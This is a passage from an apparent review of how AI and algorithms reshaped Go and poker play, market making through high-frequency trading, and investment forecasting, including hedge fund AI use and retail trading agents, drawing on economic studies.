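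*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another, move by move, in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Modern professionals keep more of the board unsettled at once than their predecessors did, and in this respect play more like the programs. But the amount left unsettled began rising around 2008, before AlphaGo, when Go programs were still much weaker than professionals, and it peaked between 2016 and 2019. Humans still make more errors as the fights accumulate.

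### Beginners or experts

The chess study suggests that weaker players gain most. Among people active throughout the 1980s, the spread of ratings widened less in the West, where players had computers, than in the Soviet Union. However, those early computers were too weak to teach the best players anything, whereas poker solvers can teach even the best.

Go is closer to the poker case, and there everyone gained. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) examines the first 30 moves of professional games from 2015 to 2019. Before the first superhuman program became publicly available in February 2017, the average move lowered its player's winning probability by 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's best move. Afterwards this loss shrank by 0.76 points, or about 30%. Less skilled professionals improved more than the top ones,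 and players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older players.

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), much the same team, studied opening patterns in *The dual edges of AI*. They found that the ten most popular corner sequences made up 67% of those started by the top tenth of professionals in 2021, against 53% for the bottom tenth. They argue that strong players learn more from a program that gives no reasons, because they can work the reasons out. This is compatible with the previous finding, although the two look opposed. The best players copied the program's openings most closely, but they had fewer mistakes to correct, so their moves improved less.

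The gains can be hard to find among the very best players. Bilalić and colleagues graded 11.6 million moves by elite chess players and found steady improvement over four decades. Only the youngest players improved markedly faster in the late 1990s, when strong chess programs and the internet reached ordinary homes. The researchers found that the neural-network programs of the late 2010s had no significant effect on the best players, though their data end in 2021.

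None of these studies included beginners. The weakest players in the chess sample had ratings of about 1,800, a thousand points above a novice, and the Go studies covered professionals. "Less skilled" therefore means less skilled among people who already train seriously. Their equivalents in poker are the good players who closed in on the best. A casual player who never uses a solver gains nothing from it and has to play against people who have used one.

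Go professionals also came to play more alike. In the 2025 study, the four most common corner sequences rose from between 8% and 13% of all corner sequences played to 37% within a few years of the programs' release. Shin and colleagues found more novelty over the same period, perhaps because players were combining a few new corner sequences in many ways across the whole board. Better play improves a game of Go, but it doesn't increase the total money poker players can win from one another. If poker players also come to play more alike, regulars will have fewer differences to profit from when they play each other, and they will still pay the rake.

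### Bots at the table

Bloomberg's *The Geniuses Who Invented the World's Best Poker Bots*, an interview with the reporter Kit Chellel, describes a group of Russian students whose program did well against university teams in the computer poker contests of 2012 and 2013. *The Russian Bot Army That Conquered Online Poker* (Chellel, Rudnitsky and Swarovskaya, 2024) places the group in Siberia. Poker players called the group Bot Farm Corporation. At first the students and a few friends ran the program themselves, then they let partners run it for a share of the winnings, and later they sold it to anyone who would pay.

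Chellel says the operation could play thousands of games a day, while a person might play a few hundred. The difference matters most at low stakes. If a player wins 4 bb/100 at the $0.25 tables, or $1 per hundred hands, playing 500 hands a day earns $5, which is too little to live on. A program that plays 5,000 hands at the same rate earns $50 and needs little attention. Bots can therefore make strong play worthwhile at tables that professionals ignore, the same tables where Romer found that solvers had changed little. Bloomberg does not report which stakes the group's customers played.

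Sites have reason to remove bots, because customers who keep losing to them complain and may leave. But a venue collects rake from bots as well as people, and Chellel found private poker clubs that were inviting bots in. People who log on and see empty tables tend to log off again, so a few bots can keep games running through quiet hours. The students started a second company, Deeplay, that sells bots to poker sites for this purpose. If a club keeps what such a bot wins, the winnings are in effect a second fee, one that customers may not know they are paying.

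People can also cheat by consulting a solver while they play, which players call real-time assistance. According to Card Player's *Man vs. Machine*, major sites have banned several well-known professionals for it in recent years. Some platforms log users' solver queries and compare them with hands played at the time. The magazine also describes a video, filmed some years ago and widely shared in January 2026, that appeared to show more than 20 computers in one house running poker accounts that exchanged information about their cards. Such collusion harms opponents even when each bot plays only moderately well.

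Neither Bloomberg nor *Card Player* reports how many accounts sites have closed or how much money they have returned to victims. A rise in closures could mean either more bots or better detection. Refunds would be more informative because they give a minimum estimate of what cheats took, but they would leave out money taken by cheats whom sites failed to catch. Nobody outside the sites knows what share of online hands bots play.

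Players can't easily judge from their own results whether they are facing a bot. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Powered Russian Bots Are Upending the World of Online Poker* (2024) opens with a Russian professional, known online as Feruell, who lost about $20,000 to a boastful stranger in a few hundred hands in 2013 and suspected a bot. He may have been right, but a loss like his is weak evidence. On the 2009–10 figures, one of the very best players would trail one of the very worst between 29% and 43% of the time over that many hands.

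### Did the casual players leave?

Bloomberg reported that players were leaving online poker "in droves", and Chellel recalls Morgan Stanley analysts calling bots an existential problem for the game. *Card Player* describes people who avoid certain sites or have given up. None of these sources gives a number, so the evidence that bots drove casual players away is anecdotal.

People also left online poker in large numbers before any of this. Of the 36,570 accounts that played at least 1,000 hands in the first half of the 2009–10 data, only 56% played a single hand in the second half. Some of the other 44% had moved to other stakes or been missed by the data collectors, but these were the committed players, and most accounts never reached a hundred hands. To show that bots drive people away, we would need evidence that players now leave faster than they used to, or that fewer new ones arrive.

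Rough estimates suggest that online poker revenue has fallen since 2013. Potter van Loon and colleagues cite an industry estimate that online poker rooms took in about €2.8 billion that year, roughly $3.7 billion at the time. In 2024 Chellel, a reporter, gave an offhand estimate of about $3 billion a year. If both are right, revenue fell by about a fifth in dollars, and by about two-fifths after American inflation. That would be consistent with a decline but not a collapse. It would not show that bots were the cause, because changes in gambling law and competition from other ways to bet could have had the same effect.

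Go shows that superhuman machines need not put people off a game. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* describes the programs as a boon that brought publicity and better teaching without making the game less popular. But Go players know when they are facing a machine, and the average amateur loses no money when beaten. Online poker players see only a username and lose money when they are beaten. This difference suggests that players object less to strong machines than to unknowingly playing them for money.

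### Live poker as a protected venue

Some of that problem disappears when the players sit in the same room. A bot cannot take a seat at a casino table, and organisers can forbid phones and laptops during a hand. Enforcement still takes work, because a player can consult a solver during a break or get advice from a friend.

Before solvers, live tournaments paid good players very well. *The Role of Skill Versus Luck in Poker* (Levitt and Miles, 2011) examined the 2010 World Series of Poker in Las Vegas. Players identified as highly skilled before the series began averaged a return of more than 30% on their entry fees, while everyone else lost an average of 15%. These figures cover a single series, and one large prize can change such an average a lot. No comparable figures show whether the gap has narrowed since.

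Entries to the series' main event suggest that amateurs still want to play live. The $10,000 event drew 6,683 entries in 2014, the year before PioSOLVER went on sale, and 10,112 in 2024. This growth counts against the idea that solvers have put the public off poker altogether. It doesn't show that players moved to live poker to escape online bots, because inflation had cut the real entry fee by about a quarter and the event can grow for reasons unrelated to computers.

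Live games that ban devices keep out bots, but not players who have studied with solvers. Live play is also slower. An online professional might play four tables at 70 hands an hour each, or 280 hands. If a live dealer manages 30, the same professional needs a win rate about nine times as high, or stakes nine times as large, to earn as much per hour. A professional driven offline by bots therefore needs either much weaker opponents or a much larger bankroll to play at higher stakes.

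## Speed: how algorithms replaced human market makers

Poker sites try to keep programs out, but stock exchanges allow them, and programs now do much of the work that people once did on trading floors. *Market making* means quoting prices at which other people can buy and sell. By the late 2000s, *high-frequency trading* firms, which use very fast programs to trade with their own money, had taken over market making on most exchanges, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026).

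### The order book

An exchange keeps an *order book* for each stock, a list of standing offers to buy and sell it. A trader who posts an offer and waits is a *maker*, and one who accepts an offer already in the book is a *taker*. When several makers offer the same price, the earliest offer trades first.

Suppose the best offer to buy a share is $10.00 and the best offer to sell is $10.02. The 2-cent gap is the *spread*. A market maker who buys 100 shares from a seller at $10.00 and sells them to a buyer at $10.02 earns $2. If the share is worth $10.01, each customer gave up a cent per share to trade immediately.

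The maker's main worry is *adverse selection*, the loss from trading with people who know more or act faster. Someone who has learned that a company is about to report good results will buy at $10.02, and the maker will have sold too cheaply. Makers usually can't tell such customers from the rest, so they quote everyone a spread wide enough to cover the losses.

### A race to an outdated price

Market makers can also lose to traders who have no private information. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame this on exchanges processing orders one at a time, in order of arrival.

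1. A maker is offering 100 shares at $10.02 when the price of index futures in Chicago jumps. Everyone watching can work out that the share is now worth $10.07.
2. The maker's program sends a message to cancel the offer. At almost the same moment, five other firms send orders to buy at $10.02.
3. The exchange processes whichever message arrives first. If it is the cancellation, nobody trades. If it is a buy order, that firm pays $1,002 for shares worth $1,007, and the maker is $5 worse off. The remaining messages fail.
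4. The maker sets the spread to cover such losses. Suppose a slow maker loses every race and makes five ordinary trades between one race and the next. Each ordinary trade earns half the spread, or $1 on 100 shares, so the five together just pay for the $5 loss. A spread of 2 cents is therefore the narrowest this maker can afford. If races came twice as often, the maker would need about 3.4 cents.

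A maker as fast as its five rivals does better than a slow one, but customers don't benefit. With six equally fast firms, the maker cancels its quote in time in one race in six, so it earns about 83 cents per race after losses. A firm that stops quoting and only races to hit others' outdated offers also wins $5 one time in six, or 83 cents per race. No fast firm will accept less for quoting than it could earn by racing, so the spread stays at 2 cents. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) show in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* that in the general model, too, fast firms earn the same from quoting as from racing at the spread where slow makers break even.

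If one of the racing firms buys a faster data line, it wins every race and collects $5 each time until the others buy the same line. Each firm is then back to 83 cents per race, minus the cost of the line. This is an *arms race*, in which rivals keep spending more but end up in much the same relative positions. The customers' $5 per race pays for it. Real firms have bought microwave links between financial centres and space on rooftops beside exchanges, according to Aquilina and colleagues, and have moved their trading programs from software onto specialised chips. In about a decade, people went from measuring the race in thousandths of a second to measuring it in millionths, and sometimes billionths.

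### What investors gained from automation

The race is only part of what computers did to trading, and most of the early evidence is favourable. Until 2003, a *specialist*, the New York Stock Exchange member responsible for a particular stock, posted its best prices by hand. The exchange then introduced autoquote, a system in which a computer posted a new price whenever the order book changed, giving trading programs quicker feedback. The exchange phased the system in over several months, so *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2008; published in a journal in 2011) could compare stocks that already had it with stocks that were still waiting.

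Spreads on the shares of large companies narrowed under autoquote, and market makers lost less to adverse selection. There was no significant change for smaller companies, but autoquote was a weaker test for those stocks and may have missed a real effect.

Makers kept more money per trade than before, although Hendershott and colleagues had expected competition between programs to reduce makers' earnings. Makers can earn more from a narrower spread because the spread covers both their income and their losses to better-informed traders. If a 5-cent spread contains 4 cents of losses and 1 cent of income, a maker who halves the losses can charge 4 cents and keep 2. The researchers think few firms had good programs at first, because such programs take money and time to build. Customers and the owners of the best programs both gained, and slower makers had to compete at narrower spreads.

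Most of the fall in trading costs seems to have come before firms were competing over millionths of a second. Aquilina and colleagues place it between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. Investors in large American shares probably gained a good deal when computers replaced people, and much less when slightly faster computers replaced fast ones.

Fast trading also makes prices more accurate. *Price discovery* is the process by which trades bring new information into a price. *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan, 2014) found that high-frequency firms tend to buy before lasting price rises, sell before lasting falls, and trade against temporary errors, both on average and on the most volatile days. The accurate trades were the ones in which the firms took other people's offers, while the offers they posted themselves suffered from adverse selection. Later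 research, which Imperial College London summarised for a seminar, credits high-frequency firms with 60–80% of price discovery, mainly through the offers they post.

These results don't show how much the extra speed is worth. *Rent Seeking by Low-Latency Traders* (2016) reports that the price of a large S&P 500 fund reacts to economic announcements within five milliseconds. A pension fund deciding what to hold for 20 years gains nothing if the reaction time falls to four milliseconds, but it does gain from a narrower spread. The case for speed therefore depends mostly on trading costs.

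### How large the race is

Futures on the S&P 500 index trade in Chicago, and funds that hold the same shares trade on the stock exchanges. Their prices move together over minutes but not over single milliseconds, so whoever sees one move first can trade the other at an outdated price. Budish and colleagues tracked this gap from 2005 to 2011. As traders invested in speed, the typical opportunity shortened from 97 milliseconds to 7, according to the Richmond Fed's summary, but the profit available from each one stayed about the same, as we would expect from the example above. Budish and colleagues estimated that this one trade was worth about $75 million a year.

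To measure the total, Aquilina and colleagues needed records of failed orders, such as an order to buy at a price that had disappeared a few microseconds earlier. Public market data leave these out. Britain's financial regulator required the London Stock Exchange to hand over every message it had exchanged with traders concerning the 350 largest British shares over nine weeks in 2015, about 2.2 billion messages. The researchers looked for cases in which traders tried to take or cancel offers at the same price at almost the same moment, with at least one succeeding and at least one failing.

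A typical share among the 100 largest had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Races accounted for about 22% of trading volume. The winner most often beat the next trader by five to ten millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly after the loser's but won because of small random delays inside the exchange's systems.

The average race was worth about £2, and in about one in five the winner had lost money when measured a second later. Even so, the races accounted for about a third of the spread that investors paid. Averaged over all trading outside the races, they cost investors 0.53 basis points, or 53 cents on a $10,000 trade. The average spread was just over 3 basis points, so Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would make trading about 17% cheaper. They put the total prize at about £60 million a year in Britain and,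 by extrapolation, about $5 billion a year in shares worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion for the worldwide figure.

The worldwide figure is uncertain because it rests on nine weeks of data from one country, collected more than a decade ago. New measurements of this kind need data that exchanges rarely release. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) found trades a few microseconds apart at the Chicago futures exchange CME and treats races as the leading explanation, but it could not confirm this because the public feed leaves out failed attempts.

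Some economists think speed mainly protects makers. *Low Latency Trading on Macroeconomic Announcements* (2021) describes an argument by Jovanovic and Menkveld that fast makers can correct their prices before others exploit them, so they lose less to adverse selection and are more willing to quote. *Rent Seeking by Low-Latency Traders* offers some support, finding that racing to trade on an economic announcement earned only about $19,000 in the S&P 500 fund and $50,000 in the futures. It also found that these profits had not grown as prices reacted faster.

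The London data suggest that the protection goes mostly to a few firms. The six most active took about 80% of the shares traded in races but supplied only 42%. The rest came from slower traders, so much of the racing consisted of the fastest firms trading against slower traders' outdated offers. A household saving for retirement would hardly notice the cost, but it would be noticeable to a fund that trades billions of dollars of shares.

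### Who earns the money

The same six firms won 82% of the speed races in London. *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017) found that differences in relative speed explained large differences in performance among fast firms in Sweden. A firm's results improved when it moved up the speed ranking by upgrading the computers it kept beside the exchange's own. An earlier draft of the paper reports that a few firms earned a large share of the revenue, a share that did not fall over five years. New firms tended to be slower, earn less and leave sooner.

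Strong players who join a poker game divide the amateurs' money among more people, but in a race between trading firms, the fastest takes the whole prize and an entrant that is almost as fast may get nothing.

Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko found that in 2010 these firms won most of their money from other active short-term traders, and some from institutions, small traders and slower market makers. The firms' profits were also unusually steady. The typical firm had a Sharpe ratio of 4.5, meaning its average annual gain was 4.5 times the usual year-to-year swing in its results. Shares held for the long run have usually had a ratio below 1.

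Exchange rebates account for part of the income. Brogaard and colleagues found that high-frequency firms lost money on the offers they posted before rebates, but made a profit in large companies' shares once rebates were included. *Intraday Forecasting Ability and Liquidity Provision of Institutional Traders* (Hao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer reward for posting offers. The study matched each purchase to a later sale by the same trader, using five stocks over one week in 2010. Positions that a trader opened and closed by posting offers earned about five currency units more than positions opened and closed by taking them, after allowing for the trader's skill at forecasting. The sample included many kinds of institution, so slower and more patient traders may explain some of the difference.

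### What happened to the floor

Before algorithmic trading, a pension fund that wanted 30,000 IBM shares might pay a broker to buy them on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, a few at a time throughout the day, to avoid pushing up the price. As Hendershott and colleagues explain, a program could do the same job more cheaply, and by 2008 nearly every large broker offered one to its institutional clients.

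Specialists and other human market makers needed at least a fraction of a second to notice that a price was out of date. Once rivals' programs could cancel offers sooner, the outdated offers left in the book were mostly those of slow makers. Hendershott and colleagues point out that this can drive slow makers out. Human market makers could have avoided some losses by quoting wider spreads, but then customers would have traded with the machines.

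For decades the New York Stock Exchange had 1,366 seats, and only someone who owned or leased one could trade on its floor. When the exchange became a public company in 2006, seat owners, including those who worked on the floor, exchanged their seats for cash and shares. Two years later the exchange replaced its specialists with "designated market makers", who still have duties towards particular stocks but quote largely by computer. In Chicago, CME closed most of its futures pits in July 2015, when they handled about 1% of its futures volume.

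These figures don't measure job losses. Brokers and specialists worked for firms that moved staff to electronic trading, and many floor traders tried trading from a screen. The closures do show that machines can take over almost completely in a market with no rule against it, even though trading kept growing.

Algorithmic trading firms have weaker ties to the market than the specialists had. The Swiss National Bank warned in 2026 that non-bank trading firms may stop quoting currencies or sharply widen their spreads in a crisis. *Bank vs non-bank* weighs this risk against evidence that the same firms supply most price discovery in ordinary times. Human market makers have also withdrawn in crises, so a fair comparison would need data on how each group behaved under similar stress.

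### Batch auctions and speed bumps

Budish and colleagues propose to end the race with *frequent batch auctions*, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then trades them all at one price.

In the earlier example, a maker is offering shares at $10.02 when their value jumps to $10.07. If the news arrives 30 milliseconds into the interval, the maker has 70 milliseconds to cancel, which is plenty for an ordinary computer. If the maker fails to cancel, the five rivals have to outbid one another instead of racing to be first, so the auction price rises towards $10.07 and the maker loses little. Speed still matters if the news arrives just before the interval ends, but a firm with a ten-microsecond lead would gain from it in only about one interval in 10,000.

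In a letter to the American futures regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim add that batching would make markets more stable, because it gives computers time to process bursts of messages. Investigators suspected that a backlog of messages played a part in the sudden swing in US Treasury prices in October 2014.

Exchanges have shown little interest in processing orders in batches instead of continuously. Mary Jo White, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, raised the idea in 2014. Six years later all 13 American stock exchanges still processed orders continuously, according to *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (2020). Exchanges earn money from the race for speed by selling fast data feeds and space beside their computers. An exchange that switched alone could also lose customers who want to trade at once, because the same shares trade on many other venues.

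Investors may also gain less than the 17% estimate suggests, because it assumes that makers would pass on all their savings. Makers kept part of the gains in New York in 2003, at least at first. Even the full 17% of a 3-basis-point spread is about $5 on a $100,000 trade.

A smaller change is a *speed bump*, a short delay that an exchange adds to incoming messages. Investors' Exchange, an American venue known as IEX, delays orders by 350 microseconds, many times the usual margin in a London race. During the delay, the exchange can update the prices of certain resting orders itself. But the delay doesn't help a maker who is trying to cancel an ordinary offer, because the cancellation waits as long as rivals' orders do. In 2019 Cboe, another exchange operator, proposed delaying only takers on one of its exchanges. This would have protected makers, but it would also have let them withdraw an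 advertised price while an ordinary customer's order was on its way. The Securities and Exchange Commission rejected the plan in 2020. Aquilina and colleagues found no broad agreement among regulators on what to do about high-frequency trading.

A venue can also sell the speed advantage. *TimeBoost* (2025) studies a cryptocurrency venue that auctions access to a fast lane in advance. Two trading firms, Wintermute and Selini, won 97% of the rounds. They paid about $580,000 and made an estimated $1.1 million to $2.1 million from trading, depending on the measure, so the venue collected about a quarter to a half of the gain. Such an auction can redirect money to the venue that firms would otherwise spend on equipment, but the two firms still received most of the gains.

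### What trading firms earn now

The firms that replaced human market makers have become some of the most profitable businesses in finance. Independent trading firms took in $114 billion in 2025, up 45% in a year, according to Hedgeweek's *Non-bank trading firms surge* (2026). Banks, which serve many more kinds of client, took in $261 billion from trading. Sen (2026) reports for Reuters that Jane Street took in $39.6 billion, Hudson River Trading $12.3 billion and Citadel Securities $12.2 billion. If the figures are comparable, those three accounted for 56% of the independents' total. Jane Street took in more than JPMorgan's trading business, and about $11 million for each of its roughly 3,500 employees.

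These sums are far larger than the money at stake in the speed race. Aquilina and colleagues' $5 billion estimate is older and covers only shares, but even market making as a whole brought the independent firms only $30.2 billion in 2025. The other $84.3 billion came from trading and investing their own capital, and includes gains unrelated to speed, such as those on stakes in private companies like the AI developer Anthropic, in which Jane Street has a holding.

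Algorithmic market making has also come with large risks. Jane Street lost $15 billion in July 2026, according to *Jane Street's big white men with sparse LinkedIn profiles* (Butcher, 2026). Other firms did very well that year. *Traders who got $2m in 2025 are doing even better in 2026* (Davies, 2026) reports that by late November Citadel Securities had matched its record 2025 revenue, and that Hudson River's revenue rose 74% in the first nine months. Davies credits a choppy market without a strong trend, in which market makers repeatedly buy from nervous sellers and sell to eager buyers. In a market that keeps falling, they are left holding what they bought. Crisil Coalition Greenwich, the research firm behind the industry totals, could not say in June whether such earnings would last.

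Trading firms have also shifted their spending. According to McMurray, in *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked*, they now compete to have the most computing power, which they use to train models that forecast prices.

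## Forecasting algorithms in investing: profits and what prices reveal

A forecast of a share price earns nothing until somebody trades on it, and trading costs money. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets*, list the deductions:

**return kept = holdings × price changes − fees − spread − price impact − delay − financing − charges particular to the venue**

Price impact is how far a trader's own orders move the price against them. It grows with the size of the order, so even with an excellent forecast, a trader can profitably invest only a limited amount. Delay can also reduce profits because part of the predicted move may happen before the order goes through.

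### One forecast, eight funds

Suppose a model predicts that a share now trading at $100 is worth $101, and that such predictions are right on average. Trading costs 0.1%, and every $1 million of buying pushes the price up by 0.1%. If only one fund has this forecast, it makes the most profit by buying $4.5 million of shares. That raises the price to $100.45 and leaves a gain of 0.45% after costs, or $20,250. Buying more would reduce the fund's total profit because it would pay a higher price for every share.

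Now let other funds obtain the same forecast, with each buying the amount that earns it most given what the others buy:

| Funds with the forecast | Each fund buys | Price after buying | Profit per fund | Profit of all funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.5 million | $100.45 | $20,250 | $20,250 |
| 2 | $3 million | $100.60 | $9,000 | $18,000 |
| 5 | $1.5 million | $100.75 | $2,250 | $11,250 |
| 8 | $1 million | $100.80 | $1,000 | $8,000 |

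The forecast is equally accurate in the top and bottom rows, but each fund in the bottom row earns about a twentieth as much. The people who sell to the funds do better, giving up $16,000 of value when there are eight funds compared with $24,750 when there is one, even though they sell nearly twice as many shares.

If the forecasting system costs each fund $1,500, only six funds can cover the expense. This is the balance Grossman and Stiglitz described between the cost and the reward of research. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, found a similar pattern in experimental markets where language models traded with one another. A model's profit rose with its own ability and fell as the group's average ability rose.

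Many promising forecasting methods fail before competitors can erode their profits. Researchers usually test trading models on past data, and they can easily include information that nobody had at the time. A language model trained on text from 2024 may "predict" a company's 2022 results because its training data included them. Zhu and Cai describe a celebrated machine-learning result whose profits disappeared after a correction for this kind of error. Their review of work up to August 2026 finds no public evidence that any general AI method earns lasting profits after accounting for costs and risk. But firms have good reason not to publish methods that work, so the public record probably understates what the best firms can do.

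### Two waves of AI at hedge funds

The decay is directly visible in the results of hedge funds, which invest for institutions and wealthy people under fewer restrictions than ordinary funds. *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (Chen, Sialm and Xu, 2026) compared AI-driven hedge funds with others, counting a fund as AI-driven if its strategy description mentioned AI techniques for predicting prices and producing trading signals. According to NBER's summary of the study, *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), the AI-driven funds beat the others by about 50 basis points a month, or roughly 6% a year, before 2017. After that, the difference was indistinguishable from zero, even for early adopters.

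The evidence is against the explanation that the AI funds crowded into the same trades, like the eight funds in the table. The average correlation between two AI funds' returns was 0.021, against 0.124 for two non-AI funds with the same type of strategy. Competitors using different methods may have found the same mispricings, or prices may have become harder to predict. AI funds also made up only about 2.7% of the sample in 2023, so a few very good early funds could have raised the average.

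A second wave began with ChatGPT. Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Asset Management*, had ChatGPT read transcripts of earnings calls, in which company managers discuss results with investors, and answer 14 questions about each company, such as whether it expected to hire. They then tested whether adding these answers to ordinary financial data better explained which shares a fund bought and sold. By this measure, 21% of hedge fund firms were using generative AI in 2022, over 40% in 2023 and close to 60% in 2024.

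Funds at the 75th percentile of reliance on generative AI earned 2–4% more a year, after adjustment for risk, than funds at the 25th. Sheng and colleagues estimated the difference at 1.8–3.5% in a May 2025 draft and 3–5% in another version. Trades that agreed with ChatGPT's signals returned 2.57% over the following quarter, compared with 0.35% for trades that went against them.

Although everyone could buy the same tool, the gains went to larger, older and more active hedge funds, especially those that had hired AI specialists before ChatGPT came out. Asset managers that did not run hedge funds showed no consistent benefit.

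The funds' clients probably did not receive the full 2–4%. Sheng and colleagues calculated returns from the shares each firm disclosed at the end of a quarter, so the figures leave out trading costs, the funds' fees and any position opened and closed between two disclosures. The measure of reliance is also noisy, because 14 variables filled with random numbers would still explain about 14% of the changes in a fund with 100 holdings. But such noise is more likely to hide a link with returns than to create one, and the researchers found no such link before ChatGPT, so the result is hard to dismiss as an accident of the method.

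The advantage may not last, though. The data end in September 2024, when adoption was approaching 60%. If the second wave follows the same pattern as the first, the advantage will have shrunk since then.

### Analysts and day traders

Sheng and colleagues connect the value of AI staff to an earlier study of stock analysts by Sean Cao and three co-authors, *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (2024). Cao's team built a program that forecast share returns from company disclosures, industry trends and economic data, and it beat most analysts. The program had the advantage when there was a lot of published information to read, while analysts did better when they had to understand a company's particular circumstances, such as financial distress or mostly intangible assets. Combining the two gave better forecasts than the program alone and removed many of its worst errors.

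Amateurs who trade for a living had very poor results long before they could consult a language model. In *The Cross-Section of Speculator Skill* (2014), Brad Barber and three co-authors estimated that fewer than 1% of day traders, people who buy and sell within the same day, could reliably make money after costs in Taiwan from 1992 to 2006. But the 500 best traders of one year went on to earn about 0.38% a day after fees in the next. In Brazil, Fernando Chague and two co-authors followed people who took up day trading in share-index futures between 2013 and 2015. Of those who kept at it for more than 300 days, 97% lost money.

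Fast trading programs may have taken some of the Brazilians' money, but they can't explain much of the Taiwanese record, which begins in 1992. As in poker, most traders lose money to fees and to a small skilled group, whether or not that group uses machines. People who trade less often do badly too. Most people who actively trade individual shares lose money or underperform, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Robinhood’s AI Agents Won’t Help You Beat the Market* (2026).

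### Agents in brokerage accounts

Amateur investors can now let a language model trade for them. In late September 2026, the American broker Robinhood gave all of its roughly 29 million customers access to agents that run on OpenAI or Anthropic models, as Roberts (2026) reports in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*. A customer can type an instruction such as "Buy $200 of Ford stock" or set up a strategy that runs overnight. More than 150,000 customers had already opened agent accounts with an earlier version for technical users. Robinhood says agents transact on its platform nearly 30 million times a day. That would be about 200 times a day per account, so the count may include actions other than completed trades.

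None of these figures show whether the customers make money. The closest evidence is a 2026 study of AI-managed household portfolios by Carlin and colleagues. Zhu and Cai report that these portfolios held concentrated positions and earned no statistically significant excess return. The study tracked the portfolios forward in time, so the models could not have known the results in advance.

People who bet on AI agents in cryptocurrency did much worse. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) examined 11 crypto funds that presented themselves as AI traders and sold tokens to the public. The funds had paper gains of more than $30 million, while the 925,323 token holders together lost $191.7 million. The median holder lost money on every platform, and the top 1% of wallets took 81.4% of the gains. But token prices had little connection with the funds' trading results, so this is mostly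 evidence about speculation in tokens. Yu and colleagues could not confirm that software, rather than a person, had made the trades.

A brokerage agent could help a customer who would otherwise trade on impulse, if the customer tells it to trade rarely, but it could also make matters worse. AI traders in the simulated markets of *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) had familiar human biases, such as expecting recent price rises to continue, and they acted on their beliefs much more readily than people do. Human investors often don't trade on their opinions, which saves them some money.

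The sums for each customer are small. Zhu and Cai report that in July 2026 Robinhood had nearly 100,000 agent accounts holding just over $100 million, or about $1,000 each. If an ordinary customer could match the hedge funds' 2–4%, the gain would be $20 to $40 a year. Suppose an agent bought and sold the whole account once every trading day, at the spread of about 3 basis points that investors paid on large London shares in 2015. It would spend about $75 a year on spreads, before any charge for the language model.

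### How better forecasts can make prices less informative

In the table of eight funds, competition moved the price from $100.45 to $100.80, closer to the true value of $101. Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, argues that whether better forecasting improves prices depends on who is looking at them.

If one investor visits a supplier and learns that a company's orders are unexpectedly strong, and another uses AI to find a subtle pattern in public reports, both move the price when they trade. But only the first brings in a fact that was missing from the public record.

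In Shimao's model every investor sees the same public record and also receives a private clue. The amount an investor trades on the clue is

**response to the clue = the clue's weight in the forecast ÷ (caution about risk × remaining uncertainty)**

Better analysis of public data changes this fraction in two ways. If published reports already suggest strong sales, the supplier's news changes the forecast by less, so its weight falls. The remaining uncertainty also falls, which encourages the investor to take larger positions. In Shimao's main numerical example, upgrading an investor group's forecasting lowers the clue's weight from 0.197 to 0.125 and the remaining uncertainty from 0.411 to 0.328. The group's caution about risk is 0.9, so its response falls from 0.53 to 0.42.

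When investors trade less on their private clues, random buying and selling obscures more of the information those clues would add to the price. Shimao measures this with the *precision of new information*, the square of the market's total response to private clues divided by the variance of random orders. Precision falls from 2.47 to 2.26 when the upgraded group, 55% of the market, first uses its new system. It falls to 2.07 after all investors have retrained their models on the changed prices, a total loss of 16%. Investors who never upgraded contribute to the later loss because they also learn from the new prices and put less weight on their own clues.

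The same price becomes more useful to investors who cannot do the analysis themselves. When sophisticated investors trade, part of their analysis ends up in the price, where investors with simpler models can use it. Shimao tested this by training small neural networks to trade in simulated markets, then adding two outside investors too small to move the price, one with a limited model and one with a stronger network. As the share of the upgrading group using the stronger network rose from zero to 100%, the improvement in forecasts from seeing the price grew by 12.4% for the limited investor and shrank by 6.8% for the investor with the stronger network.

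The reward for upgrading shrank much more. Shimao measured it as the guaranteed sum that an investor would value as highly as access to the stronger network, and it fell by 44%, from 0.0213 to 0.0119 in the model's units of money. The table of eight funds showed the same kind of decline, because rivals took a share of the profit. Here the investor can also infer from the price some of what rivals have learned, and so has less need to repeat their work.

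All of these figures come from simulated markets. The neural-network results rest on three training runs. The effects pointed the same way in all three, but the traders' models were still changing when Shimao took the measurements. The stronger network has 4,260 adjustable numbers, which is tiny by current standards. The percentages are therefore illustrative, and the direction of the effects matters more than their exact size.

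Even the direction of the effect depends on the assumption that the private clue and the payoff concern the same thing. For example, a mining company's value depends on its ore and on the price of copper, but a geologist's clue concerns only the ore. If AI gets better at predicting copper prices, an investor faces less risk from copper and can bet more on the geologist's clue, so more private information could reach the price. Shimao's theorem does not cover such cases, though private information was still lost in some simulations where the clue covered only part of the payoff.

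### Tests with company data and language models

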